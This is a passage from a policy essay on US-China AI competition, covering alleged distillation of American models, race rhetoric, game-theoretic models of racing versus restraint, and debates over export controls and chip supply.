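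No single Chinese company is America's main rival either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese developers, among which the lead keeps changing. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were each the best or joint-best Chinese developer at some point in 2026. Washington could cripple any one of them and barely slow China down. But China has to divide its scarce chips among them.

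### How much of the progress is copied?

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale." The alleged method is fairly simple:

1. The company opens a large number of accounts with an American developer, often through intermediaries, because the developer does not sell to China.
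2. It sends the American model many carefully chosen questions and tasks, for example in programming.
3. It saves the answers, including any reasoning the model shows, and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

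Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, Reuters reported in November. Developers everywhere do use large models to train smaller ones, usually their own, and distillation is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones, and a company that uses thousands of fake accounts presumably knows about the ban. The officials' defense doesn't answer the complaint about how the companies distilling these models got access to them.

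The more important disagreement for judging China as a competitor is over how much of its models' progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the copied material would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little text to build a frontier model, and a company still needs the chips and engineers to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

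But a small amount of the right text can improve a model a lot. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly from its own R1 model, to train several small models, including some based on Meta's Llama. The small models became much better at mathematics. A Chinese developer that already has a strong general model could similarly train it on Claude's answers to teach it to reason through a problem or carry out a long task. Distillation could therefore account for a good part of the last few months of catching up, though not for most of the Chinese models' ability.

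Mowshowitz takes a similar view of Kimi K3, writing that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story." The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why the model is so much worse at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block many requests for cyberattacks, so a copier would collect few examples to learn from.

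In the autumn, American companies made copying harder and the gap grew, as the unnamed official would predict. But in the same months Chinese developers were short of chips and American companies were releasing new models unusually quickly, so what the two people told Reuters could explain the wider gap just as well.

If the official is right, the Chinese threat to American leadership is smaller than it looks. A company that depends on copying can copy a better model only after that model is available, so it can follow closely but will struggle to overtake. The claims that China owes its progress to theft and that it is about to win are therefore hard to reconcile. Hawks who make both could more consistently argue that copying gives China most of the benefit of American research at a fraction of the cost, which would be a serious problem even if China never took the lead.

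### What China is competing for

China is the main competitor for the purpose of deciding where the US government should direct its export controls or its spies. It is the only other country whose companies build models near the frontier, and it has the electricity, factories and researchers to stay close. If the United States stopped developing AI for two years, China, rather than any third country, would very probably take the lead.

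The label misleads when people take it to mean that China is about to overtake the United States. On the best evidence, China lagged by four to eight months for most of 2026, depending on the task, and the gap was growing at the end of the year. An American company with that lead could delay a model by a month for safety testing and still be ahead of every Chinese developer. It might fall behind an American rival, but an agreement with Beijing wouldn't solve that problem.

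UK AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before abilities that now exist only in closed models reach open ones, and estimated it at four to seven months for hacking. If Chinese developers keep releasing their best models openly, a hospital that American AI could break into today may have about that long to fix its software.

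## The claim that America is in an AI race with China

Many American politicians go further than calling China the main competitor. They describe a race in which the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will gain so much that winning must be the priority. Chang wants to race ahead because he thinks agreements can't work, but these politicians argue mainly from how much the winner would gain, so their case doesn't depend on whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

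### What the winner is supposed to gain

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, mostly talks about power. At a Breitbart News event in March 2026 he warned that if China wins, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us," according to *Exclusive* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. In June he told a Senate hearing that the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military high ground, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Two weeks later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that bit Peter Parker, saying it "has the ability to create superpowers." Mast cast America as the hero and China as the villain, according to Quaggin's *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026).

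Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican on the House's China committee, says Beijing wants economic and political leverage from AI, and she warns against over-regulating American developers (Fox News, *China’s AI growth is about ‘economic and political leverage,’ Rep Hinson says*, June 2026).

Vice President JD Vance focused more on selling American AI to other countries. In Paris in February 2025, he told other governments that American AI would be the "gold standard" and the United States their "partner of choice," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that a country that bought from an authoritarian regime would be "chaining" itself to a master that wanted to seize its information infrastructure. Vance didn't name China, but his examples of cheap, subsidized exports were security cameras and 5G equipment. He also said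 that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

The most ambitious proposal came earlier, in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to call for a federally funded "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of every lower-rated one. All 12 commissioners approved the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

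A few months later, Axios (2025) asked commissioner Michael Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks to confront, but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a good reason to prefer that Washington control AGI rather than Beijing, but the builder's form of government matters much less if nobody can control it.

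Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains in more detail how a lead might grow. A country with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Its models then help design their successors and speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. It particularly fears a Chinese lead because dictators have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI may remove that need.

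These prizes differ in how much the loser would suffer. If Chinese AI cured cancer, a possibility Banks raised, Americans would presumably get the drug too. Setting the world's standards is worth something, but customers can mix systems from both countries. For example, the American company Perplexity has let its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot. Losing would be most dangerous if the winner gained military dominance, so the case for coming first depends largely on whether a lead in AI would bring that dominance.

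### Whether there is a finish line

Some strategists expect the first country with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to gain a "decisive strategic advantage," a lead that no rival could close. A January 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts this. Unless the advantage were immediately decisive, Chinese developers would probably follow closely, much as the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve real dominance and criticizes the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan for assuming "a single finish line and a single victor." Even Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly implies that the contest will end.

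The bomb is a slightly awkward precedent for the skeptics, though. During those four years the United States could have attacked the Soviet program but chose not to. A hawk has no reason to expect the same restraint from Beijing.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes a different part of the argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If national power comes from using a technology widely, inventing it a few months late does little harm. Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. He mentions three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely with AI-written code and, for a time, spent every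 Friday cleaning up that code.

Anthropic claims nearly the opposite, that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years." Each is probably right about some uses. An army that wants AI to command swarms of drones has to buy the drones, retrain its officers and rewrite its plans, while an intelligence agency can start using a model that finds software flaws the day it gets it. So being first may matter a great deal in hacking but hardly at all in logistics.

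One reader complained that Ding's essay, published in late May 2026, barely considers AI that rapidly improves itself. That complaint has become stronger since, because American companies now use their own models for a growing share of their research. Faster invention doesn't make a hospital or an army reorganize faster, but an AI system that can do a whole job without supervision may require less reorganization than a tool people have to learn.

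### What Beijing is aiming at

Helberg also told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The commission's full report is nearly 800 pages long but offers no evidence for this claim. It mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

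Chinese plans mostly support the view that China is not racing to build AGI. The 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington set a goal of world leadership by 2030, but its target for the AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, which suggests ordinary industrial growth more than a technology that would overturn the balance of power. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, aims to spread AI across industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Even that phrase is less ambitious in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI."

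Spending and chip allocation are better evidence than plans, because a government can hide its intentions more easily than its spending. A serious state project to build AGI would have to pool China's scarce chips, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

However, comparing Beijing's plans with the ambitions of American companies is a little unfair. The American pursuit of AGI is mostly private too, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Chinese companies may be in much the same race as American ones, with far less money. The official silence about AGI is also ending. An essay in *Qiushi* that warns party officials about an "intelligence explosion" shows that people close to the leadership are thinking about one, though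 not that Beijing wants it.

China can aim at adoption and still be competing. Rapley (2026), *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. If Ding is right about where national power comes from, the marathon matters more. Anthropic accepts a version of this, since it thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Ding replies that China has a "diffusion deficit." For example, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. But China is far ahead in factory robots, so it may be slow to adopt some technologies and quick to adopt others.

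The hawks can reasonably reply to this evidence about Chinese plans that Beijing's intentions could change faster than the United States could regain a lost lead. Xi could make AGI a national priority in one meeting. Kuiken told fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies for a warning.

This is a strong argument for keeping a lead, but a change of mind in Beijing would not by itself give China more chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, China would probably need years to act fully on a new ambition, and satellites could spot the largest new data centers. The hawks' reply therefore supports export controls and close surveillance much more than it supports skipping safety tests, because testing uses up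 little of the American advantage in chips.

### Who is racing whom

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI as a justification. This fits the commercial pressure on those companies. Anthropic notes that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones, so an American developer that delayed a release would lose customers mainly to other American developers. In 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns, according to Thorbecke. Both companies have nevertheless kept releasing stronger models.

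American companies have for years cited China when arguing for public money or looser rules. According to a Transformer article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's action plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

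The argument has also helped companies fight safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," and the governor vetoed the bill. California then passed SB 53, which requires much less than SB 1047 would have. The best American models have stayed ahead of China's since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is some evidence that a state can regulate frontier developers without giving China the lead, though it doesn't prove that stricter rules would be harmless.

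In Paris, Vance raised the same suspicion of self-interest about the other side, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should wonder who benefits. Both suspicions are reasonable, but a self-serving argument can still be right, so neither shows whether AI is dangerous or what Beijing intends.

A bigger problem with the goal of winning is that people use it to justify opposite policies, so a politician's promise to win the race doesn't tell voters whether he would sell chips to China. Banks and Anthropic want to win by keeping advanced chips from China. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

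### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game helps locate the disagreement about safety. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If only one races, it gets a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise each gets 50. A catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by *L*. The probability of a catastrophe is 2 percent if both hold back, 10 percent if one races and 13 percent if both race. These numbers are invented.

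| Choices | Your expected result | *L* = 300 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 − 0.02*L* | 44 | 30 |
| You race, they hold back | 100 − 0.10*L* | 70 | 0 |
| You hold back, they race | 0 − 0.10*L* | −30 | −100 |
| Both race | 50 − 0.13*L* | 11 | −80 |

At *L* = 300, racing is always the better choice. If the other country holds back, racing brings 70 instead of 44. If the other country races, racing brings 11 instead of −30. Both countries therefore race and get 11, although both would get 44 if they both held back. Without inspections and penalties, a promise to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

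At *L* = 1,000, each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, because 30 is better than 0. If it expects the other to race, it prefers to race too, because −80 is better than −100. A promise to hold back could be useful even without penalties, since neither country wants to break it if it trusts the other to keep it.

The general rule is fairly simple. Racing always improves a country's share of the prize by 50. It adds 8 percentage points of risk if the other country holds back, and 3 points if the other country is racing anyway. If *q* is the probability that the other country will hold back, racing is better when

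50 > (0.03 + 0.05*q*) × *L*.

At *L* = 1,000, that means a country should race if *q* is below 40 percent. Whatever it expects the other to do, it should race if *L* is under 625 and hold back if *L* is over about 1,667.

In the game, Chang can consistently fear AI and still want to race, because someone who puts *q* near zero should race at *L* = 1,000. Vance might reach the same conclusion by thinking that safety precautions barely reduce the risk. If racing added only 1 percentage point to the risk whatever the other country did, restraint would make sense only if *L* exceeded 5,000.

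Banks could fairly object that the game understates the harm of losing, since a country dominated by China would be worse off than one that merely won no prize. Suppose losing the race lowers a country's payoff by 100. At *L* = 1,000, the payoff from holding back alone would then be −200, and a country would have to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

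Each side's language can affect the other's *q*. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when Washington published its action plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. If *L* is around 1,000, such language could start a race between two countries that would both rather hold back. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" partly because such talk could make it real. Beijing can have the same effect on Washington. Rapley expects Beijing to tell worried Americans to restrain their own companies while China carries on.

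The game also makes restraint harder than it would be in reality in one respect, because each country chooses once and without seeing the other's choice. A real country that was several months ahead could hold back for a few weeks, watch what its rival did, and start racing again if necessary, which would require much less trust.

### An older model of the same problem

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so being less careful helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

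A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward rivals. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. In the game above, losing lowers a team's payoff by 100 and a disaster lowers it by *L*, so *e* is roughly a third when *L* is 300 and a tenth when *L* is 1,000.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *μ* = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

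| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, but they show that more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. Knowing who is ahead does too, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners. This result doesn't count against Thorbecke, who wants each government to know more about what the other fears and what precautions it is taking, rather than how good its models are. Evidence that a rival is being careful would raise *q* in the first game and make restraint easier.

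Ding cites Armstrong and colleagues to cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would make AI safer. The passage he quotes is about adding more teams, not the size of a lead. In their model, when capabilities are public, the leader is more careful the larger its lead over its nearest rival, which supports Anthropic's claim. However, Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and doubling the American lead over China would not change the distance between these companies. The leader might still be somewhat more careful than the model predicts if it would rather lose to another American company than to a Chinese one.

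## The proposal to combine talks with maximum pressure

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire proposed that Washington talk to Beijing about AI safety while doing all it could to slow Chinese AI. Unlike Chang, he wants a bigger US lead partly because he thinks it would make an agreement possible.

McGuire has worked on both parts of the proposal. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration. Under Biden he worked in the White House science office and then spent almost three years at the National Security Council, where he became deputy senior director for technology and national security. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he describes how he and his colleagues arrived at the October 2022 chip controls. This experience means that he knows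 the subject well, but also that he is defending his own work.

### From a bigger lead to an agreement

The plan depends on a chain of causes:

1. Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls.
2. The American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24.
3. Beijing comes to see American AI as a grave threat, and decides it would gain from a deal that limits both countries, even if the limits on the United States are modest.
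4. The two governments reach an agreement.
5. Beijing complies, because it fears that superior American models would detect cheating and that Washington would retaliate.

Safety talks would run alongside the pressure. McGuire thinks they could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, but would not change Beijing's mind on their own. He would keep export controls off the agenda because, by his account, the Chinese delegation in Geneva talked about little else.

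McGuire rejects two alternatives to maximum pressure. Washington could loosen its controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing would keep an agreement and not turn its stronger AI against the United States. McGuire objects that this relies on China's goodwill. Washington could also leave policy as it is and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating, but McGuire does not want to rely on a disaster "terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus."

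Washington could instead keep its present controls and work on smaller measures, as Singer suggests. The incident channel is a small example. Trump and Xi agreed on it four months after McGuire's essay, without a catastrophe and before the controls got much tighter, whereas it took a near-war for Washington and Moscow to agree on a hotline in 1963. McGuire could fairly answer that a hotline doesn't limit anyone's AI.

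A bigger problem with the analogy is that American and Soviet leaders in 1962 feared a war that would have destroyed both countries, whereas under McGuire's plan Beijing would mainly fear the United States. Fear of a shared disaster gives both sides a reason to stop, but fear of a stronger rival is also a reason to catch up. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections, and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. Moscow refused and tested its own bomb three years later. But the Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads than the United States when it signed the partial test ban in 1963. So a country that is behind may agree to a limit, but being behind didn't make Moscow agree to one quickly.

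The fifth step is more plausible than it looks, because a wide lead reduces the gain from minor cheating (*G* in the earlier comparison), even if American models turn out to be bad at detecting it. A secret project that gained China three months would matter a great deal if China were four months behind, but would barely matter if it were 24 months behind.

Still, the plan could easily fail, because all five steps have to work. If each had a 70 percent chance of working once the previous ones had, a figure made up for illustration, the whole plan would work about 17 percent of the time. A hawk might not mind those odds, because the United States would still have a bigger lead if the plan failed after the second step. The odds should matter more to someone who mainly wants an agreement, since that comes only at the end.

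### The 2 percent estimate

Other estimates support McGuire's figure that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, though it may be slightly high. In June David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, gave Congress figures from the Institute for Progress, which expected the Chinese company Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips this year. That is between 0.9 and 2.3 percent of the roughly 6.89 million it expected for the United States. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts the output of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1 percent of what its American competitors produce.

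The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a higher figure for 2026, the same 4 percent that Anthropic cites, but it compares Huawei only with Nvidia and assumes that Huawei makes two million chips. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

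But Chinese developers can use more computing power than China makes. They can buy American chips under license, rent them abroad or obtain smuggled ones, and Chinese factories can use American equipment to make more chips. McGuire calls these loopholes "a policy choice that can be changed."

### Chips that Washington is willing to sell

The Trump administration has changed its policy on licensed sales several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the Biden controls, and in July it reversed that decision. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. McGuire calls the policy "incoherent" and points out that American AI companies are short of chips themselves.

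For months Beijing didn't want Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May because Beijing objected. The newsletter AI Central describes contradictory conditions, with Washington requiring the chips to stay inside China and Beijing telling companies to use Nvidia's chips only in their operations abroad.

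In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report from November 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200 is still the best chip China can buy with a license. He attributes a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips and thinks China is "probably many years behind."

Bessent's account fits what happened in the spring, but it is harder to reconcile with the $35 billion of orders that Chang mentions. The Council on Foreign Relations also lists a Reuters story from November 19 in which a House committee says that Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. Some of those chips may not have been delivered, and many may be weaker than the H200, so Bessent could still be right. But if they were all H200s and all arrived, they would be equivalent to roughly 360,000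 B300s, more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Licensed sales could therefore undo much of the shortage that McGuire's plan relies on.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. McGuire said on a podcast that DeepSeek could have trained its entire V4 model on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without breaking the law. The Biden administration introduced some restrictions just before leaving office, but the Trump administration withdrew them.

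On November 16 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this loophole. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) describes its main parts in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Suppliers now need a license for any data center worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports.

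The threshold for data centers is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the measure used in the export rules. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A company that wanted 32,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, would have to spread them across more than 40 data centers to stay under the limit, assuming it applies to each site separately. That is strict enough to matter, but Washington can still grant licenses, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which might make it easier to disguise other work.

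The rule followed a smuggling scandal. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. Commerce had opened an investigation of the company in 2024, so officials had known about the problem for two years.

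Washington has done the least about chipmaking equipment. Five companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the advanced machines, and McGuire considers controls on them the foundation of the policy. He complains that the Trump administration has not updated these controls, which the Biden administration did regularly. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, planned to double its production of fairly advanced chips in 2026, according to AI Central. Some senators want to force the Dutch and Japanese to match American restrictions. Nobody has really tried maximum pressure yet, so it is hard to say whether the plan works.

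### Algorithms, compute and the promised lead

The 2022 controls were based on a theory that AI would keep improving as developers trained it with more computing power. McGuire says some of his colleagues were certain of this, while he thought it was a strong possibility. If the theory was right, a country without enough chips would fall further and further behind.

New figures from Anthropic complicate the theory. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves, Revealing Three Powerful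 Internal Models") reports that Kaplan also claims a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run.

In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's very best models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) ("Anthropic Says It Trained Most of This Year's Claude Models With Under 10²⁶ FLOPs") reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may also need more.

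Even so, China already has many times the chips needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so export controls can't realistically stop a Chinese company from training one model of this size. To widen the lead, the controls will have to work mostly by slowing the research that comes before the final training run.

They might do that, because Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which depends on running huge numbers of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the speed of progress in algorithms is proportional to

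(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If China had as much research labor as the United States but a tenth of the compute, its algorithms would improve about 35 percent as fast, or about 17 percent as fast with a fiftieth of the compute. However, the model leaves out copying. Chinese developers can read published papers and distill American models, so they would fall behind more slowly than the model predicts.

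McGuire doesn't say how long the lead would take to grow. It can't grow by more than a month per month, since even if China stopped completely, the United States would need ten months to turn a lead of eight months into one of 18. If China advances at a fraction *f* of the American pace, the lead after *t* months is

8 + (1 − *f*) × *t*.

| China's pace, compared with America's | Months until the lead is 18 | Months until the lead is 24 |
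|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 16 |
| 25% | 13 | 21 |
| 50% | 20 | 32 |
| 75% | 40 | 64 |

A lead of 18 months within two years is therefore possible, but only if China's progress slows to well under two-thirds of the American pace. The gap grew in the autumn of 2026, but too early for the November rule to have caused it. A developer who learned to do much more with few chips could erase much of the lead, and Kaplan's figures suggest that such discoveries have been common.

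### Mallaby's alternative

Sebastian Mallaby, the journalist who interviewed McGuire for the podcast, is also his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations. Mallaby supported the chip controls in the *Washington Post* in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. In April 2026, after a trip to China, he argued in the *New York Times* that the controls had failed and that the US and China should strike a deal on AI safety, according to The Wire China.

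According to Newser's summary of the article, *Op-Ed* (2026), Mallaby thinks Chinese companies got around the chip controls by renting data centers abroad, combining large numbers of older chips and quickly copying American advances. Their models trail American ones by only months, and China may be ahead in industrial uses such as mining and rail maintenance. Mallaby thinks Washington can't stop China from building powerful AI, so he would give up the controls in exchange for a joint strategy, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

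McGuire says DeepSeek didn't surprise him, because in early 2025 a company could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He expected the controls to hurt more as frontier models needed more chips. Kaplan's figures weaken this reply, at least for training runs. McGuire's other evidence is better. He points out that Chinese executives and officials keep complaining about lacking computing power, and thinks that without the controls China would have built some of the largest AI data centers in the world, as it has built so much else.

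Washington allowed renting, one of Mallaby's three workarounds, until November. McGuire accepts that a developer can combine weaker chips, and told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters is quality multiplied by quantity. But Huawei is short of both. Copying is the hardest workaround for McGuire to deal with, because chip controls do nothing to prevent it.

Mallaby and McGuire disagree mostly about whether the United States can get 18 to 24 months ahead of China in AI. Mallaby thinks a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly companies and armies put AI to use. McGuire partly accepts this, but says faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

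One problem with Mallaby's trade is that Beijing should not concede much for the removal of controls that have failed, so if it would concede a lot, the controls are probably working. Beijing also has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so Washington shouldn't have to offer chips in return for its help. And China would keep the chips if it later stopped cooperating. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is a fair warning against expecting too much of them, but McGuire's plan requires only that they slow China down.

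### Pushing China to make its own chips

Controls also give China a reason to stop depending on American technology. Castro writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that they increasingly appear to undermine American goals. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Beijing has responded by giving one senior official control over both science policy and funding for "bottleneck technologies," and by pooling computing power nationwide, much like an electrical grid. If this works, Washington will eventually lose its leverage, and American companies will have lost a large market.

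McGuire's best reply is that when Washington offered China the H200, a much better chip than Huawei could make in quantity, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. China had also been spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before 2022. If Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells, selling more chips won't keep China dependent, but it will help Chinese developers in the meantime.

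The forecasts also support McGuire's case for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But China has often industrialized faster than foreigners expected, and SMIC is already trying to make more advanced chips than Washington thought its older machines could produce. The controls probably give the United States an advantage for a few years rather than a permanent one. If the lead takes two or three of those years to build, McGuire's negotiators would have little time left to use it.

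### Whether a dominant America would accept limits

McGuire expects Beijing to seek an agreement that puts "even modest constraints" on American AI. Since he refuses to offer chips, those constraints would be the American concession. But if the United States were two years ahead, it might see no reason to accept any. American companies would lobby against them, and politicians who had promised to win the race would have to justify slowing down after winning it. Beijing could foresee this and decide that catching up was safer than relying on the United States to limit itself.

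McGuire doesn't discuss this objection, but he could reasonably answer that limits would be less of a sacrifice for a country with a long lead, because it can slow down without losing that lead. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. The delay was easier for Anthropic because it was ahead. The United States would still want Chinese developers to stop releasing dangerous open-weight models, and might have to accept something in return. The 1963 test ban is also encouraging, since Washington accepted it despite its lead in warheads.

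These examples show only that a country or company that is ahead can accept some restraint. Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes, and the test ban still allowed both countries to test underground and build as many bombs as they wanted. A limit on frontier AI would require more restraint than either of these. Washington could make the plan more credible by stating now which limits it would accept once it was far ahead, though a later president could ignore the promise.

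### Whether pressure would end the talks

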